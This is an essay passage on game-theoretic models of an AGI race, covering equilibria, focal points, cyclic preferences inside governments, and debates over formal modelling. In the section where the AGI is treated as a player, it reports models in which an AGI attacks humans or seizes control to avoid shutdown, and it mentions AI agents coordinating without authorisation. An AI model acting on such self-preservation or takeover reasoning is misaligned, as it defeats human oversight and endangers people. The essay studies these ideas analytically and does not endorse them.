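If both factions have a discount factor of 0.9, all four patterns are equilibria. In the last one, A exploits B, but B would put up with it because rebelling would leave B with 1 per round instead of 1.5. Repeated dealings can therefore sustain a race, a pause or an unfair bargain, and an analyst could claim afterwards that the theory allowed whichever one occurred.

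As AGI approaches, another round becomes less likely and the patterns in the table disappear from the bottom up. The prediction is clearest just before AGI arrives, when mutual racing is the only pattern left.

The political scientist Stephen Walt describes in *Rigor or Rigor Mortis?* (1999) how this problem affected a model of deterrence. Harrison Wagner had shown in 1992 that the model had an equilibrium in which a strong state always retaliates against a first challenge, to discourage a second. Barry O'Neill then found another equilibrium in the same model, in which neither strong nor weak states retaliate and the second challenge always comes.

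Game theorists have tried to shorten the list of predicted outcomes by adopting stricter definitions of rational play, for instance by excluding threats that nobody would carry out. But as Walt points out, the prediction may then depend on which definition the analyst prefers. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested instead that people settle on a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone, such as a river as a border. A round number like MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations might serve as one. But what stands out depends on people's history and culture, which the mathematics mostly leaves out.

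A modeller could also reply that a model with several equilibria may describe the world accurately. If two laboratories would each keep to a pause if they expected the other to, the outcome depends on their expectations. The model then can't predict what they will do, but it shows that a negotiator should try to change those expectations.

### Who plays, and who moves first?

Before solving a game, the analyst has to decide who the players are, what each knows and who moves when. Any of these decisions can determine the result.

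In the stag hunt described earlier, players get 3 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival gets 0. If they choose at the same time, there are two equilibria in which neither player randomises, and the theory doesn't determine which one they will reach. Suppose instead that A chooses first and B sees the choice. If A holds back, B does better by holding back too (3 against 2), and if A races, B does better by racing (1 against 0). A can work this out, so it holds back and both get 3. Letting B see A's move removes the uncertainty without changing the payoffs. To apply this to AGI, a modeller has to judge whether a government could see that its rival had slowed down.

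Walt contrasts two models of how crises turn into wars. In James Morrow's model, war is impossible unless the states are uncertain about something, while in Marc Kilgour and Frank Zagare's, deterrence can fail without any misperception. Walt takes this as evidence that people can build a model to produce any conclusion they want. The two findings are less opposed than he suggests, because a state can be uncertain about its rival without being mistaken about it. Still, much of the disagreement over racing for AGI comes from what the models assume, such as whether a second racer adds to the danger.

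Defenders of formal models usually argue that these models make their assumptions easy for critics to find, as the one by Abraham and colleagues does. Walt answers that mathematics can also hide an assumption so well that readers need considerable time and effort to find it.

### Factions with several minds

Most models treat a government or company as one player with consistent preferences. If it prefers racing to a joint project and a joint project to a pause, it must also prefer racing to a pause. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that a group can break this rule even if none of its members does. Suppose three ministries decide AI policy by majority vote:

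| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | Race | Joint project | Pause |
| Technology safety | Pause | Race | Joint project |
| Trade | Joint project | Pause | Race |

Suppose two of a government's three ministries prefer racing to a joint project, two prefer a joint project to a pause, and two prefer a pause to racing. No set of payoffs can represent the majority's preferences, because they form a cycle. If the ministries first vote between racing and a joint project, and then between the winner and a pause, they will choose a pause. If they first vote between a joint project and a pause, and then between the winner and racing, they will choose racing. Whoever chooses the order of the votes can get any of the three policies, even if no minister's preferences change.

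A president who decides alone would make the government a single player again, at least until the next election. Otherwise, a modeller can treat the ministries as players in their own game, as in the OpenAI board example. But modelling the politics inside two governments as well as the rivalry between them requires many more payoffs, which nobody can measure either.

### A prize that may not be decisive

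The models of a winner-takes-all race assume that AGI brings a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that supporters of racing seem to imagine some level of capability at which an AI system can overpower any system one level below it. If progress is more gradual, a faction might need to be at level 30 while its rivals are still at level 15 to gain that advantage.

They give several reasons to think that such a lead would be hard to get. If each advance costs more than the last, following is cheaper than leading, and a follower can also train its systems on the leader's outputs. A rival state might steal the model. They put AI companies' security at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where level 5 can stop the best-resourced states. Rivals could also sabotage the leader's data centres. Military strength may depend largely on having huge numbers of weapons such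 as drones, which even a very capable AI system could not produce without factories.

One objection is that AI systems able to improve themselves could turn a small lead into an enormous one before anyone caught up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make people more likely to lose control, in which case no faction would hold the advantage. This is a good reason not to want the race, but it doesn't show that a leader who kept control would lack a decisive advantage. They accept that their case is not conclusive, partly because AI might make it much harder to steal from laboratories.

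The possibility of catching up can change the game. If the runner-up in the first race table has an even chance of catching up, after which the two share the prize equally, winning is worth 0.75 on average instead of 1, and losing is worth 0.25 instead of 0. The cutoffs for C fall from 4 and 8.5 to 1.75 and 4. Two factions with a C of 3 would then be in a stag hunt instead of a prisoner's dilemma, and with a C of 5, each would hold back regardless of what the other did. A guarantee that the loser would receive a quarter of the prize would have the same effect, if anyone could enforce it.

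However, factions act on what they believe AGI will bring. If two governments are convinced that it will be decisive, they may race for it and accept all the risks, even if the winner's advantage turns out to last only a few months.

### When the AGI is a player

In nearly all the models so far, AGI is something that factions own. In the example of a coalition between A, B and C, holding the AGI added 10 to a faction's strength, which let any of the three overrule its partners, so the coalition broke up. That assumes the AGI obeys whoever holds it. If it instead acts for itself, as a fourth faction with a strength of 10, it is in the same position as D in the model of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, and A, B and C can safely unite to remove it. Whether the coalition holds together therefore depends on whether the modeller treats the AGI as property or as a player.

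METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents had already coordinated with one another without authorisation.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, model a conflict between humans and an AGI whose goals differ from theirs. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AGI down or retraining it to have different goals. The payoffs to humans come first:

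| | AGI attacks | AGI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore the AGI** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack. Threatening to punish the AGI would not help, because it already expects humans to shut it down.

Salib and Goldstein consider giving AIs a legal right not to be deleted. In their example, this right would raise the payoff of an AGI that obeys humans who exploit it from 0 to 1,500, and lower the humans' payoff from 5,000 to 3,500. The AGI would still rather obey than fight, which would get it 1,000, and the humans would still rather exploit it than leave it alone, which would get them 3,000, so there is no war.

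If attacking a passive opponent is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the remedy fails. The AGI needs more than 1,000 to obey, which would leave humans with less than 2,999. They would get 3,000 by leaving the AGI alone, and an AGI that expected them to do so would attack.

Because the remedy is so fragile, Salib and Goldstein prefer to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue. A contract not to destroy each other would be worthless, since the victim could not go to court afterwards. But courts could enforce billions of small trades between humans and AIs, such as computing power for a new medicine. Over time, they argue, the gains from trade would exceed anything either side could seize. This argument requires that humans have something the AGI wants and that the AGI run some risk by attacking, so they limit it to systems of moderate power. They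 also acknowledge that a stag hunt or a game of chicken might describe the conflict better. In chicken, each side wants the other to back down, but a clash is the worst outcome for both.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates when an AGI would gain by seizing control. The AGI receives a payoff of 1 in each period it runs, and in each period there is a fixed chance that humans shut it down for good. It can remove that risk by seizing control, which brings a one-off loss. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown, cooperating is worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50. Seizing control is worth 99 minus the loss, so the AGI would do it if the loss were below about 49. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown, it would do so only if the loss were below about 3.7.

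Saklakov concludes that peace is possible only if the AGI would lose by fighting, because otherwise humans who understood its incentives would shut it down first. Humans who only suspected that it would gain by fighting might do the same, so an AGI would need to be safe and able to convince them that it is.

The calculation assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt led to an immediate shutdown, the AGI in the first example would need at least a 51% chance of success for even a costless attempt to be worthwhile. Humans could also reduce the AGI's incentive to attempt a takeover by making a shutdown less likely. Cutting that chance from 1% to 0.1% per period would lower the highest cost it would accept from 49 to 8.

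Both models treat humanity as a single player. Salib and Goldstein argue that this is reasonable because the law coordinates people, so the police and even the army would support a company trying to shut down its AI. In a struggle between factions, one might instead protect the AGI in return for its help against the others. Saklakov mentions that factions might bid for an AGI's loyalty but leaves such contests to future work.

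### Is the mathematics worth it?

Security scholars argued fiercely about formal models long before anyone applied them to AGI. In his 1999 article, Walt said that a theory should be precise and consistent, original, and supported by evidence, and he put more weight on originality and evidence than on consistency. He accepted that mathematics could expose mistakes, as when Robert Powell used it to show that the more determined state doesn't always prevail in a nuclear crisis. But he thought that most of the recent models restated familiar ideas in mathematical form. One elaborate model, for example, found that states do not start crises when they are convinced that the other side has the advantage. He even included Fearon's theory of war in this criticism, although he considered it useful. He also thought that few modellers had tested their models carefully.

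Walt also objected that many models assume people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, when experiments show that they often don't. The objection applies to the earlier secrecy examples, in which A drew exact conclusions from B's silence. A real government might ignore the silence or read far too much into it.

Walt's critics defended rigour. In *All Mortis, No Rigor*, Zagare (1999), whose work Walt had criticised, called formal models "the strongest possible protection against improper argumentation" and accused Walt of tolerating inconsistency. Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow replied that consistency is the first test of a theory because it is necessary, though not sufficient, for understanding international politics. In *The Contributions of Rational Choice*, Lisa Martin (1999) noted that Walt ended with a plea for diversity but criticised how he had built his case.

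*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* shows that a greater danger from AGI need not slow the race to build it if the danger is the same whoever deploys first. This would have been easy to miss without the algebra, because many people would assume that greater danger must slow a race. But the algebra can't show that the danger really is the same. That takes evidence, and the record of such forecasts in other conflicts is mixed at best.

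### Fables and forecasts

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein doubts that formal models can predict what people will do or tell them how to act. In *Economic Fables* (2012), he compares models to fables because both leave out most of the world to make one idea clear. The story of the tortoise and the hare makes its point even though real tortoises don't enter races. A government could likewise learn from a model of the AGI race that a shared danger may deter nobody, and then ask whether its own situation has the feature that produces this result. It should not expect the model to give the probability of a war.

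A model of an AI race can do harm if readers treat it as a forecast. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry that the case for racing could become self-fulfilling. They argued in 2025 that no real race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries. The export controls and rival blocs of 2026 make that claim harder to defend, but they don't show whether talk of a race helped cause them.

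Suppose two governments are in the stag hunt above, where each should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. Each puts that chance at 60%, so both hold back. Then an influential report calls a race inevitable, and each lowers its estimate to 40%. Both now race, and the report appears to have been right. If it had predicted continued restraint, that would have come true too. In a prisoner's dilemma, the report would have made no difference, because both governments would already have been racing.
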